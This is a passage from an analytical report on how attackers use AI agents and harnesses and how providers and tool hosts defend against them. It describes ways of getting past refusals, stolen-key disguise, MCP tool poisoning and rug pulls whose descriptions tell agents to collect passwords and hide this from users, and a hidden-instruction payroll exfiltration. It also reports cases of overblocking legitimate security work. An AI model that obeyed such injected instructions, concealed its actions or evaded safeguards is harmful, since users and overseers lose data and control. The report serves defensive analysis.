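In the espionage campaign, Anthropic could compare the attackers' many accounts. No single provider could do that in the firewall campaign, so investigators had to combine records from several companies or find the attacker's own machine, which held the stolen data, plans and code together. The attacker's carelessness made it possible to find the machine. Carelessness also exposed the attacker in the Unit 42 case, when the agent responded to a command by starting a file server in the wrong folder and published the attacker's entire workspace. A more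 careful attacker might leave investigators with only the fragments held by each company.

Attackers can also hide from the providers they use. The attacker in the Unit 42 case sent traffic from Claude Code and Codex through a third-party relay, which makes it harder for a provider to trace requests. Other attackers use stolen provider keys, so their requests appear under another customer's name.

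A provider can sometimes act even when it sees only part of a campaign. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused some requests and that, before the researchers contacted it, it had disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign. But the attacker's main model came from DeepSeek, so disabling that account couldn't end the campaign.

Sharing evidence between companies would help with this. AWS gave technical indicators to partners and published two of the attacker's network addresses, the kind of detail critics had wanted from Anthropic in 2025. But it warned that indicators have limited value because the attacker relied on open-source programs that legitimate security testers also use.

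### Attack harnesses that anyone can download

The attackers in the 2025 espionage campaign built their own framework, but by early 2026 an attacker could start with a public one. Williams reports that the FortiGate attacker was using HexStrike, a publicly available MCP tool, in December 2025 and had replaced it with ARXON within eight weeks. HexStrike gave the attacker a working tool while they built ARXON for their own purposes, probably with a model's help.

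A second public harness, CyberStrikeAI, may also have been used in the campaign. It combines more than 100 security tools with a model that decides how to use them. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security company Team Cymru found it in use at the address that had scanned for FortiGate firewalls, and concludes that the attacker used it to carry out the campaign. SC Media's *Novel CyberStrikeAI tool exploited in attacks* reports that Team Cymru saw 21 addresses running the software between 20 January and 26 February, and that one of them had communicated with breached firewalls. That links the software to the attacker's server but doesn't show how many of the break-ins it helped with. The other 20 addresses may have belonged to other attackers or to people only testing the software.

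Anyone can use a public harness to get the kind of help that Singer and colleagues measured. A provider can close an account, but a harness's developer has little control over the software after release because nobody can recall every downloaded copy.

Hermes Agent, a harness that attackers use, is a general framework rather than a dedicated attack tool. But Unit 42 found that it had no built-in safety layer and came with an optional add-on for getting around a model's refusals.

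### Hosted and self-hosted models

A provider can still oversee the use of an open-weight model when it hosts the model itself. DeepSeek publishes the parameters of its main models, but the attacker in the Unit 42 case used the company's hosted service. DeepSeek could therefore have read his requests and closed his account, which it couldn't have done if he had run the model on his own hardware.

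Attackers in the documented cases mostly used hosted models. The espionage group used Claude on Anthropic's servers, and the FortiGate attacker used at least two commercial providers. The attacker in the Unit 42 case set up tools for several companies' models and still chose a hosted one. This makes sense because attackers who use a hosted model don't need expensive hardware and don't have to keep the model running themselves.

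Attackers may also have little reason to stop using hosted models if those models rarely refuse them. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* examined logs that AI tools had left on attackers' machines. In most cases, attackers got a model to comply just by claiming to have permission. One attacker whose model kept refusing switched to an uncensored model, which completed the work. The report doesn't say whether that model ran on the attacker's own hardware, so the case is evidence that refusals can lead attackers to switch models, but not that refusals lead them to self-host.

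Unit 42 believes the attacker it studied chose DeepSeek because it had few safety controls, and that the controls on Western models probably made them less useful. OpenAI's account of refused requests supports this. The evidence about Claude is weaker because the recovered Claude Code history contained only ten entries, mostly connection tests and checks of which model was in use. Price, language or easier access could also explain the choice of DeepSeek.

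This evidence probably understates how often attackers host their own models. Providers can report only on their own customers, and the logs that Cisco Talos studied came largely from cloud-based tools. Researchers may never learn of an attacker who runs a model privately. The cases show that hosted models are common in attacks, but not what share of attackers use them.

If stricter refusals and monitoring push more attackers to host their own models, checkpoints outside the model provider will matter more. A self-hosted agent still depends on outside services for some tasks. The attacker in the Unit 42 case found targets through FOFA, a search service for internet-connected systems, and the operator of such a service can limit searches or close accounts. The target's defences also work regardless of where the model runs.

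### What kept the attacker out

The FortiGate attacker got in where an administration page was open to the internet and required only a password. Closing the page to outsiders would have stopped the password guessing. Requiring a second factor, such as a code from the administrator's phone, would also have stopped it, unless the attacker could obtain that too. AWS recommends both measures. It also recommends separate passwords for the firewall and the network behind it, because a reused password from the settings file could give the attacker access to other systems.

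Networks with stronger internal defences also did better. The attacker's notes record repeated failures against victims that had updated their software or closed the connections the attack needed. In one confirmed break-in, the attacker concluded that the victim's most important systems were "well-protected". When simple methods failed, the attacker usually moved on to an easier target.

This was a success for the organizations that resisted, but it does less to protect everyone else, because an attacker who can scan thousands of networks with little effort will probably find another with a weak password. The attacker also had only modest skill, and a more capable attacker or model might have found a way into the same networks.

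The attempts in the Unit 42 case failed for similarly ordinary reasons. One product had a risky setting turned off, and another required a login to reach the forms the model needed. The researchers say the attempts failed narrowly, because systems with weaker settings would have been open to attack. Palo Alto Networks sells defences against such attacks, but the point is sound because the model had found the right kind of weakness.

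If an attacker gets in, the victim can still look for unusual behaviour. AWS suggests watching for remote logins from unexpected places and for attempts to copy the database of account credentials. The victim can't tell from these signs whether a person, a script or a model is behind the activity, but doesn't need to know that to respond. Backups that even an administrator can't alter would limit the damage if the attacker then used ransomware.

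### Why signed requests don't stop a malicious agent

A website can manage agents more easily if it knows who operates them. Operators who want to cooperate can identify themselves with a cryptographic signature, which is better evidence than an unverified name. The operator creates two linked keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. For each request, the operator's software uses the secret key to compute a signature from details such as the website's address and the current time. The website checks the signature with the published key. An impostor can't produce a valid signature without the secret key, and the time lets the website reject an old request that someone has copied. HTTP Message Signatures, an internet standard, defines how to attach such a signature to a web request.

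With this system, a shop could admit agents from operators it trusts and limit how often they visit. If an agent misbehaved, the shop could report the request to the operator, who could look up the customer behind it. But a signature, like an MCP access token, is not evidence of a request's purpose, so a hijacked agent or one working for a fraudster would still produce valid signatures.

An attacker who writes his own harness can leave the signature out. His requests then look like those of any other script, or he can make them resemble a browser's. A public website can't refuse all unsigned requests, because its human visitors' browsers don't normally sign theirs either. But only a few known people need a firewall's administration page, so its owner can refuse anyone who doesn't prove their identity.

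## What one provider sees: Anthropic's records of banned accounts

Amazon and Anthropic each described one large campaign. To learn how a wider range of attackers use a model, Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for hacking-related misuse. The records cover only Claude users whom Anthropic noticed, so they are limited evidence about attackers in general.

### How Anthropic chose and scored the accounts

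Anthropic banned the accounts between March 2025 and March 2026, after finding them through automated safeguards and its own investigations. Guru and colleagues left out other accounts banned in the same period because there wasn't enough detail about their activity to classify it.

Anthropic summarized what each user had done, and Guru and colleagues matched the actions in these summaries to techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, the public catalogue that also lists the espionage campaign. ATT&CK sorts techniques into 14 tactics, which roughly follow the stages of an attack, from researching a target to causing damage. The accounts produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics.

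Each account also received an AI Risk Enablement Score from 0 to 100, which is the sum of three parts: the threat the user seems to pose, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or possible impact. Traditional risk formulas multiply their parts, so a zero in one makes the whole risk zero. If a user has built working malware with Claude but Anthropic has no evidence that he used it, multiplication could give him a score of zero because there is no known victim. Addition still counts his intent and the help he received. The score therefore measures how much concern a case deserves and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

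### What the users asked Claude to do

Most of the banned users wanted help preparing an attack. Claude helped 560 users (67%) with malware, and 84% used it to evade detection. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, or getting from one computer to others inside a network. The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.

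Guru and colleagues also tested which features of an account went with a high score.

| Feature | How common it was | Relation to the risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Used Claude Code | 80% of accounts | No detectable difference from users of the chat application or the API |
| Number of techniques | Median of 16 | Weak (correlation of 0.27) |
| Technical skill | Not given as a share | Weak (correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the score) |
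| Lateral movement | 6.5% of accounts | Average score of 56.4, against 46.8 for all accounts |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the score rose in exact proportion to the number of techniques, and 0 would mean no such relation. A correlation of 0.27 means that the number of techniques accounts for only about 7% of the variation in risk (0.27 squared). This makes sense because the count is the same for a user who asks Claude to explain 16 techniques and a user whose harness has Claude carry out 16 in a row.

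The result for lateral movement needs more caution because the score includes impact, and a user who is moving through someone's network has probably already caused some. Guru and colleagues removed technical skill from the score before comparing the two, so that they wouldn't be comparing skill with itself. They don't describe a similar adjustment for lateral movement, so the scoring method may have produced part of the gap.

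### What a sample of caught accounts can't show

A sample of banned accounts leaves out everyone Anthropic failed to catch. Those users may be more careful, or their requests may look more ordinary. The 80% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how many honest customers use Claude Code. The way the sample was selected may have raised the figure too, because a coding agent leaves a record of commands and results that makes its users' activity easier to classify.

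Bans also cut the records short. If Anthropic closes an account while its owner is still writing malware, its record will never include lateral movement. The 6.5% figure could be low because attackers seldom use a model at that stage, or because Anthropic stopped many of them before they reached it.

The rise from 33% to 56% has similar problems. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. They think behaviour changed as well, because observations of users looking for accounts on a network rose by 8.9% while observations of tool-building fell by 12%. But better detection of activity inside networks could also have produced that shift. They also conclude that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but shares within a selected sample can't establish that.

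Finally, accounts don't always match attackers one to one. The espionage group used many accounts, so a study that counts accounts could count one attacker several times or include only a fragment of an attacker's work. The data are better evidence of what attackers try to do with Claude than of how common each kind of attack is.

### Harnesses in the hands of spies, criminals and activists

In September 2026 Anthropic published case studies of misuse that it had stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. It picked the most notable and novel cases, so they are even less typical than the 832 accounts. They show that the method of GTG-1002, the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign, has spread to a range of attackers. State spies, criminals who extort companies and a lone political activist all used harnesses that ran Claude through several stages of an attack. Some built their own harnesses,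 and others downloaded or adapted PentAGI, a public harness for security testing. People still usually chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen.

The main state-linked case is GTG-20006, a Russian espionage operation. Anthropic considers its attribution consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a group linked to the Russian state. The operation targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies and drone manufacturers. It took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa.

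The most unusual use of Claude in this operation was to keep the attacker's programs from being recognised by security software. Attackers normally have to spend time rewriting a program once security software can recognise it. GTG-20006 had agents test its programs against security products and change any that were recognised, repeating the process until they no longer were. The human operators still chose the targets, but they mainly adjusted the written instructions that guided the agents.

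Anthropic argues that this shifts the burden back onto defenders. It doesn't compare how long the agents took with how long defenders needed to respond, so the size of the shift is unclear. The method is also more effective against software that recognises known files than against defences that look for unusual behaviour, such as a login from a new country.

In July 2026, Microsoft described the operation's use of hotel Wi-Fi systems, which gives part of this account outside support. Press coverage gives less support. For example, CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* relies on Anthropic's own evidence.

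### How a stolen key makes an attack look like a customer's traffic

GTG-50029 was a single French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, news media, think tanks and their software suppliers in the spring of 2026. According to Anthropic, the activist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets and took about 140,000 records from one campaign platform, including people's political opinions. The activist also built a site where anyone could search by name for people connected to a political movement.

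The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys. Developers sometimes leave a key in software they publish. The activist wrote a scanner to find such keys and check which still worked. Another program spread the activist's requests across the working keys.

Suppose one of the keys belongs to a translation company. Its servers attach the key to thousands of requests a day, and the attacker's harness attaches the same key to its own requests. The provider's server accepts the key and records both kinds of request under the company's account. The attacker's requests therefore appear to come from the company, which has a payment history and a record of good behaviour, and the company pays for them. Anthropic describes a stolen key as something to sell, a source of computing power and a disguise.

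The provider can still notice a change in the content of requests, because a translation company has little reason to scan other people's networks. Requests might also arrive from an unfamiliar network address or at odd hours. These signs are weaker if the customer runs a coding assistant with thousands of users, since its traffic already varies. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one stolen key for about three weeks. The activist and these criminals took keys from customers' software or systems, not from Anthropic's.

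Resellers cause a related problem, because one account's history can combine the activity of many customers. Anthropic investigated one account over research on dangerous viruses and found that it was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days.

### Refusing and blocking single requests

A provider's first defence is to train the model to refuse harmful requests, but refusals often stop only part of an operation. In one propaganda campaign, Claude refused to name real people as militants, so the operator attributed the accusations to anonymous sources.

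OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of cyber jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These percentages don't describe ordinary use. In similar tests reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), other models wrote the prompts specifically to defeat earlier OpenAI models, which puts those earlier models at a disadvantage. The tests also leave out every safeguard except the model itself.

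The second defence is classifiers, which check each request while the model is in use. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* describes two categories of blocked requests. Anthropic blocks all users from getting help with ransomware or mass data theft, because such requests have almost no legitimate purpose. Only approved users can get help with work that defenders may need to do, such as exploiting a weakness to prove that it exists. OpenAI also uses classifiers, including some that check text and some that examine the model's internal calculations.

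### Why most alerts would be false

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. In an invented example, a provider handles 10 million sessions, of which 100 are malicious. If its classifier catches 95% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, it flags 95 malicious sessions and about 100,000 harmless ones.

| Type of session | Sessions | Alerts |
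|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 100 | 95 |
| Harmless | 9,999,900 | 99,999 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 100,094 |

The chance that a given alert is real is

$$\frac{95}{95 + 99{,}999} \approx 0.00095,$$

or about 1 in 1,050. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each alert, the whole set would take more than 8,000 hours. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would still leave about 10,000 false alerts for the same 95 real ones.

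A provider therefore can't reasonably ban someone for one alert, but it can choose a response that does little harm if the alert is wrong. With Claude Fable 5, Anthropic can pass a blocked question about hacking, biology or chemistry to an older model, Opus 4.8. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports that, according to Anthropic, this happens in under 5% of sessions. At 5%, 10 million sessions would produce 500,000 switches, far too many for people to review. But an honest user whose question is switched loses only some quality in the answer.

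### Why patterns across calls matter

The provider can do much better by counting alerts for each account. Suppose the same 10 million sessions come from 500,000 accounts with 20 sessions each, and five attackers, with one account each, are responsible for all 100 malicious sessions. The provider reviews an account only if the classifier flags at least 5 of its 20 sessions. Each attacker would have about 19 flagged sessions and would almost certainly be reviewed. If false alarms fell at random, an honest account would have about a 1.4 in a million chance of being reviewed, so reviewers could expect fewer than one honest account. They would examine about six accounts instead of 100,000 alerts.

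However, some honest accounts trigger more false alarms than others. Suppose 2,000 of the honest accounts belong to security testers, whose work triggers an alert in half of their sessions. Nearly all of them would reach the threshold, and the reviewers would have to find five attackers among about 2,000 accounts. This is still a much smaller job, but the reviewers can't tell a tester from an attacker by the count alone.

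Attackers can also avoid the threshold. If they spread the 100 sessions over 100 accounts, no account reaches five alerts. If they use a key stolen from a business, their sessions are counted with the business's own. A business with 10,000 sessions would expect about 100 false alerts, and an attacker's 20 sessions would add about 19. Even without an attacker, a business of that size would see a total that high a few percent of the time.

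Providers therefore need other evidence, such as links between accounts, the order of tool calls or a change in a customer's normal behaviour. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that a provider can't detect the most sophisticated misuse by checking each interaction separately and then discarding it. OpenAI has given its monitoring systems more context from other conversations when an account appears high-risk. OpenAI also makes the model refuse a wider range of requests from such accounts, so it can act on a suspicion without banning anyone. A stolen key weakens these measures because the thief benefits from the honest customer's low-risk rating.

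Sometimes harm can't be detected from a single conversation. A company in China ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played over 4,700 invented people and talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. Anthropic found that the instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-play app. The company deceived users by claiming that its service was fully human and through the way it charged for messages, but a classifier that processed only one conversation had no access to either.

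### Bans and shared intelligence

A provider can ban an account once it is confident that the account is malicious, but the ban has no effect on anything the user has already built. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes a consultant who used Claude to build a phone surveillance platform in Mali. The platform ran on local models, so it kept working after Anthropic closed his account.

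Attackers can also open new accounts. Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it linked to Alibaba, which was using Claude's answers to train its own models, but the traffic quickly moved to a second set of accounts. Anthropic can now demand proof of identity from accounts that show signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans those that fail. This makes replacement accounts harder to obtain. The identity check does less against stolen keys, because the account's real owner can pass it, and cancelling the key interrupts the owner's service.

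Sharing evidence lets others act where the provider can't. Anthropic's September report includes network addresses and website names from several cases, while its 2025 report on the espionage campaign included neither. Anthropic also told other AI companies how the dating apps had used their models. Anthropic itself found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a group that investigates Russian influence.

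OpenAI (2025) similarly said that it bans accounts that break its rules and shares findings with partners where appropriate. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (OpenAI, 2026) adds that attackers may use more than one model, as the FortiGate attacker did. Readers cannot tell from the two companies' case reports which one stops more misuse, because each company chooses which cases to report and does not know how many it missed.

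### Verified access for defenders

Blocking risky requests also blocks some legitimate work by security professionals. Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes being blocked when he asked Claude Code about new settings for Git, a common program for tracking changes to code. AppSec Santa (2026) reports a similar block on a question about how a worm that attacks Claude Code steals access tokens. These individual complaints don't show how often such blocks happen, but Anthropic acknowledges that it sometimes blocks legitimate work.

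Anthropic's verification programme for security professionals is meant to reduce such blocks. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels:

| Level | Main uses | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming weaknesses | Individuals and organizations |
| Red Team Access | Authorized attacks on systems to test them | Organizations, with up to 75 users by default |
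| Specialized Access | Authorized tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organizations, with up to 25 users by default |

Anthropic checks applicants' identities and asks for more evidence at the higher levels. For example, a testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a recognised accreditation. Extortion and mass destruction of data remain forbidden at every level. In the invented example, the programme lets reviewers distinguish many of the 2,000 testers from the five attackers.

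Verification can't prove that each use is legitimate, because an approved tester could still attack a system without its owner's permission. Anthropic largely relies on organizations to confirm that they have this permission. Anthropic therefore requires data retention for most participants so that it can monitor them.

A verified account is also more valuable to a thief. Anthropic's Defense Access currently accepts only API keys that expire within seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will accept no long-lived keys. OpenAI's equivalent programme is Trusted Access for Cyber. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individual applicants must pass a government ID check. OpenAI also requires them to use a physical security key, and gave existing members until 1 October 2026 to comply. These rules protect the most permissive accounts,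 but not the ordinary customers whose keys GTG-50029 collected.

The companies also accept that their restrictions will hinder some defenders. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants, and planned to allow advanced security work first for a small group of testers and later through the Daybreak Blue access programme. Anthropic may reject an organization because of the laws it operates under, or because it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. Independent researchers can get Defense Access but not Red Team Access, however skilled they are.

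### Keeping records without reading everyone's work

A provider can compare requests only if it has kept them. In June 2026 Anthropic began keeping all prompts and replies for its most capable models for 30 days, including those of business customers whose earlier agreements promised no retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one will work. A classifier that judges each version separately might miss the attempt, but the provider can detect it by comparing the stored requests.

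The drawback of storing conversations is that confidential material stays on another company's computers. A bank's prompts may contain customer records, and a law firm's may contain privileged advice. According to Anthropic, its staff can't read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in limited circumstances, such as after an automated flag, and each access goes into a log that the reviewers can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

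*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Anthropic dropped the requirement after business customers complained that they couldn't use the models with sensitive information. Anthropic plans to let eligible customers keep the logs in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Automated systems will search recent traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen keys and send any alerts to the customer's staff, so Anthropic's employees won't need to read the conversations. Until this system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 without any retention, which means Anthropic temporarily gives up some of the evidence it considers necessary.

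The plan should work well against stolen keys, because the customer is the victim and knows its normal traffic. It offers less protection if the people who receive the alerts are involved in the misuse. An attacker could also spread requests across several customers' keys, so that each customer receives only a few weak alerts and no one can detect the campaign without comparing alerts across customers.

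## Poisoned tools and forbidden tools: rules in the prompt compared with rules in code

An agent's owner can guard against hijacking with an instruction in the model's prompt or with a rule in ordinary code.

### How a tool can carry instructions

A web page, email or file that a tool returns can carry an attacker's instructions. So can a tool's description, if the attacker runs the tool server or has altered it. Yang and colleagues name three attacks of this second kind. In tool poisoning, a description contains harmful instructions. In tool shadowing, one server's description changes how the model uses another server's tool. In a rug pull, a server changes its tools after the user has approved them.

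*Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes a rug pull that Pillar Security found in August 2026. An MCP server offered two harmless tools, one for formatting text and one for summarizing it. After a client made three ordinary calls, the server began to return different tool descriptions, which instructed the agent to look for passwords and access keys and to hide this from the user. Anyone who tried the server once or twice before approving it would have noticed nothing wrong.

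The attacker tried to spread the server by proposing changes to other people's projects on GitHub. One account submitted 23 proposals in 74 minutes, most of which added the server to a project's settings. When Fogel reviewed the proposals, no project had merged any of them and only four were still open. Pillar saw the altered descriptions on the live server and matched them to its public source code, so there is little doubt about how the attack worked. Fogel reports no stolen credentials.

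Fogel recommends that the host store a fingerprint of each tool's description when the user approves it. If the description later changes, the host should ask the user to approve the tool again. This simple rule in code would catch this attack, but not a tool whose description stays the same while its code changes.

That happened in September 2025 with a package that posed as the MCP server of the email company Postmark. According to Postmark, the package behaved normally for 15 versions, and the next version secretly copied users' emails to an outsider. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the upload to 15 September and the harmful version to 17 September, so the package built its good record in only two days. Nothing misled the model in this case. It wrote a correct call to send an email the user wanted to send, and the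 tool also sent a copy to the outsider.

A host can also test how a server behaves before trusting it. In *MCPShield*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a layer that makes trial calls with invented data, runs the tool in isolation and later reviews the record of its behaviour. They tested six models against 76 malicious servers, and the layer raised the average share of attacks resisted from about 10% to about 95%. For rug pulls, it raised resistance from zero in every model to an average of between 79% and 98%, depending on the model. A language model judges the trial calls, so the layer can make mistakes, and a server that behaves well for long enough will pass the trial stage.

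### A test sandbox that gave up its keys

Anthropic describes a hijacking by GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal who had previously attacked hotel-booking and financial companies. The target was a vendor in the AI industry that ran automated evaluations in a sandbox. The attacker got malicious instructions into the sandbox and used them to extract the credentials stored there, including the vendor's production API keys for several AI providers.

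The vendor could have run its evaluations with separate keys that had a low spending limit, or kept the keys outside the sandbox, as Anthropic does with GitHub credentials in the cloud version of Claude Code.

The attacker switched to the stolen keys to continue attacking the vendor and other targets. A further campaign from the same infrastructure targeted roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, repeating one successful method with small changes. The attacker also tried more than a dozen ways to access an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed. Anthropic says that the keys came from customers' systems and that the attacker never compromised Anthropic's own systems.

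Anthropic doesn't say how many of the thirty companies lost keys, so the case shows how quickly an attacker can reuse a working method but not how often it works. The case also involves both misuse and hijacking, because the attacker directed his own agents against other companies' automated systems.

### An allowlist in the prompt

The easiest defence against unwanted instructions is a clear instruction from the agent's owner. In *Prompts Don't Protect*, Uppala (2026) tested how well such an instruction keeps a model away from forbidden tools.

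Uppala assembled 507 tool descriptions for real services and labelled each by area, such as payments or analytics. In each of 200 tasks, the agent had permission to work in one area, but the request pointed towards a tool in another. A quarter of the tasks named the forbidden operation, a quarter implied it, a quarter included a claim of special authority, and a quarter began with a harmless request. In one task, someone claiming to be the company's finance chief asked an analytics agent for an urgent refund. The model could choose from between 71 and 182 tools, except when the gateway hid the forbidden ones.

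The table shows how often each model chose a forbidden tool.

| Model | No guidance | Allowlist in the prompt | Gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

In the "no guidance" condition, the prompt didn't specify which tools the model could use, so those figures don't measure disobedience. Uppala's abstract misleadingly says that models chose forbidden tools at these rates even when instructed not to. The figures do show the risk of giving an agent every tool and relying on it to guess which ones it may use.

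The allowlist column is the best test of a rule in the prompt, because this prompt listed every permitted tool by name and forbade the rest. The rule worked well for Llama but badly for Qwen, which chose a forbidden tool in 58% of the tasks that only implied the forbidden operation. Haiku was most vulnerable to claims of authority, which succeeded 22% of the time despite the allowlist.

Uppala also required the models to call a tool every time, so they couldn't refuse or ask a question. This probably made Haiku look worse than it would in normal use. In a follow-up with different requests, the models could choose not to call a tool. When the permitted tools couldn't satisfy the request, Haiku with the allowlist made no call 99% of the time, compared with 35% for Qwen and 13% for Llama.

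The experiment used only one wording of the allowlist and three fairly small models, so a better prompt or a stronger model might bring the rate down. But even a low rate can be a problem when an attacker can keep trying. If each differently worded attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, the chance that at least one of twenty would succeed is

$$1 - 0.96^{20} \approx 0.56.$$

### How a gateway brings the rate to zero

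In Uppala's design, each agent has a signed token that records its role, and a policy file lists the labels each role may use. The gateway applies the policy twice.

1. The agent asks for the list of tools. The gateway verifies the token and returns only the tools whose labels match the role, so the analytics agent never receives a description of the refund tool.
2. The model writes a tool call. The gateway looks up the named tool and refuses the call if the role doesn't permit it. This stops a call to a forbidden tool even if the model guessed the name or found it in injected text.
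3. If the role permits the tool, the gateway forwards the call to the server.

The zeros in the table follow from this design and would be the same for any model. Refusing forbidden calls would be enough to stop them from running. Hiding the tools as well means the model never sees forbidden tools it might try to call. It also shortens the prompt, since Uppala estimates that an allowlist for a 500-tool registry would add about 25,000 tokens to every request.

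Uppala puts the added delay at under 2 milliseconds per request. That holds for a typical tool-list request (the median was 1.5 milliseconds), but 5% of requests took more than about 2.5. These measurements come from a single machine, and a real network would add more delay. The delay would still be small next to the model's own response time, which is usually at least half a second.

Hiding tools can affect ordinary work too. On 140 permitted requests, Llama chose correctly 82.1% of the time with the gateway and 77.9% with the allowlist in the prompt. Qwen did worse with the gateway, at 48.6% compared with 60.7%. Uppala attributes such differences to how each model responds when the list of tools changes, and reports that the gateway never refused a permitted call.

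### What the zero covers

The guarantee depends on how the tools are labelled. The gateway shows a tool if any of its labels matches the agent's role, so an analytics agent would receive a tool labelled both "analytics" and "payments". A general tool causes a bigger problem, because an agent that can run any command and has the right credentials can contact the payment service without the refund tool.

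Uppala's design also assumes that the tool servers can be trusted. The gateway would pass on a poisoned description from an approved server, and it would have allowed every call to the fake Postmark tool. The design doesn't cover an agent that hands a job to another agent with wider permissions.

Even when servers are honest and labels are correct, an agent can use a permitted tool to do harm. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, tested a monitor that ran outside the model and allowed file deletions only within the scope of a signed token. In 1,350 trials, no file outside a token's scope was deleted. The monitor blocked 83 attempts to delete such files, including 34 that used a symbolic link, a file that redirects a program to another location. Checking only the written path would have allowed those 34.

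But Leong also tested requests that came through an intermediary with a valid token. In 31 of 42 such trials, the intermediary got the agent to delete files within the permitted scope. The monitor could verify that the token covered those files, but not that their owner wanted them deleted.

Leong describes the 1,350 trials as a check that the code works, not as a measure of its resistance to a determined attacker. In 750 of them, the monitor rejected a forged, altered, replayed or unsigned record before any model ran. A separate set of 473 attacks exposed one flaw in the monitor's code, which Leong then fixed. A guarantee "by construction" therefore also depends on whether the code matches the design. Leong published no code or data with the paper, so other researchers can't yet repeat the tests.

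### Two permitted tools and a stolen payroll

Suppose a small firm's office agent has two tools, `read_file` and `send_email`, and its role permits both. The owner asks it to read a new invoice and email her a summary, but an attacker has hidden instructions in it.

| Agent's action | Gateway's decision | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the invoice | Allows `read_file` | The hidden instructions enter the model's context |
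| Reads the payroll file | Allows `read_file` | Salaries and bank details enter the context |
| Emails the payroll to an outside address | Allows `send_email` | The attacker receives the data |
| Emails the summary to the owner | Allows `send_email` | The owner receives what she asked for |

The agent never uses an unauthorized tool, so Uppala's measure would record no violation. An allowlist of network destinations wouldn't help either, because the stolen data leaves through the firm's own mail service.

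The firm could forbid the agent to send email once it has read a private file, but that would block the agent if the owner asked it to send the payroll to her accountant, which takes the same two tools in the same order. A better rule would also check the recipient, allowing the payroll to go to the accountant's address and requiring the owner's approval for anything else.

It is harder to tell which emails contain private data. The model could reword the payroll or put a few salaries in an ordinary message, and a program that searches for exact copies would miss them. The safe approach is to assume that anything the model writes after reading the payroll may contain payroll data. The harness would then have to treat even the invoice summary as confidential. The agent could still send the summary to the owner, but it would need approval to send it to the supplier.

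Rules for a large collection of tools have to refer to types of tools, such as those that read private data and those that send data out, because there are too many combinations for anyone to write a separate rule for each. Uppala's 507 tools form $507 \times 506 / 2 = 128{,}271$ pairs.

*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) presents a system of this kind. The system gathers facts about each tool from its description, its requests to the operating system, trial runs and its source code. Written rules then determine whether the tool is safe to install and whether the agent can use it for the current task. One rule covers the payroll problem by treating access to sensitive data followed by network traffic as dangerous.

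In a test of 20 scenarios, the rules, a conventional scoring program and a language model given the same facts all gave the right answer every time. The written rules were therefore no more accurate, but a security team can read them and see why they blocked a call. When Ravindran and Deochake removed the rules about combinations and about differences between a tool's stated and actual behaviour, the results became much worse.

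Identifying malicious tools was harder. The rules reached 88% accuracy on 16 tools, half of them malicious. This figure and the paper's other accuracy measure are consistent with the system missing two malicious tools and blocking no harmless ones. Adding facts from the source code revealed more risky behaviour but also led the system to block more harmless tools. These results show that the approach can work, but they cover too few tools and scenarios to give a reliable estimate of its error rate.

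### The cost in completed tasks

Restricting how data moves between tools makes an agent less useful. Maloyan and Namiot (2026) measured this loss in *Breaking the Protocol* for data passing between MCP servers. They tested three older models, including GPT-4o, in set-ups where the attacker controlled one server.

| Rule for data passing between servers | Successful attacks | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
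| No restriction | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| User must approve | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| Forbidden | 8.7% | 61.8% |

They also tried a rule in the prompt telling the model never to pass data between servers without the user's confirmation, but attacks still succeeded 47.2% of the time. Enforcing approval outside the model worked considerably better, which agrees with Uppala's results.

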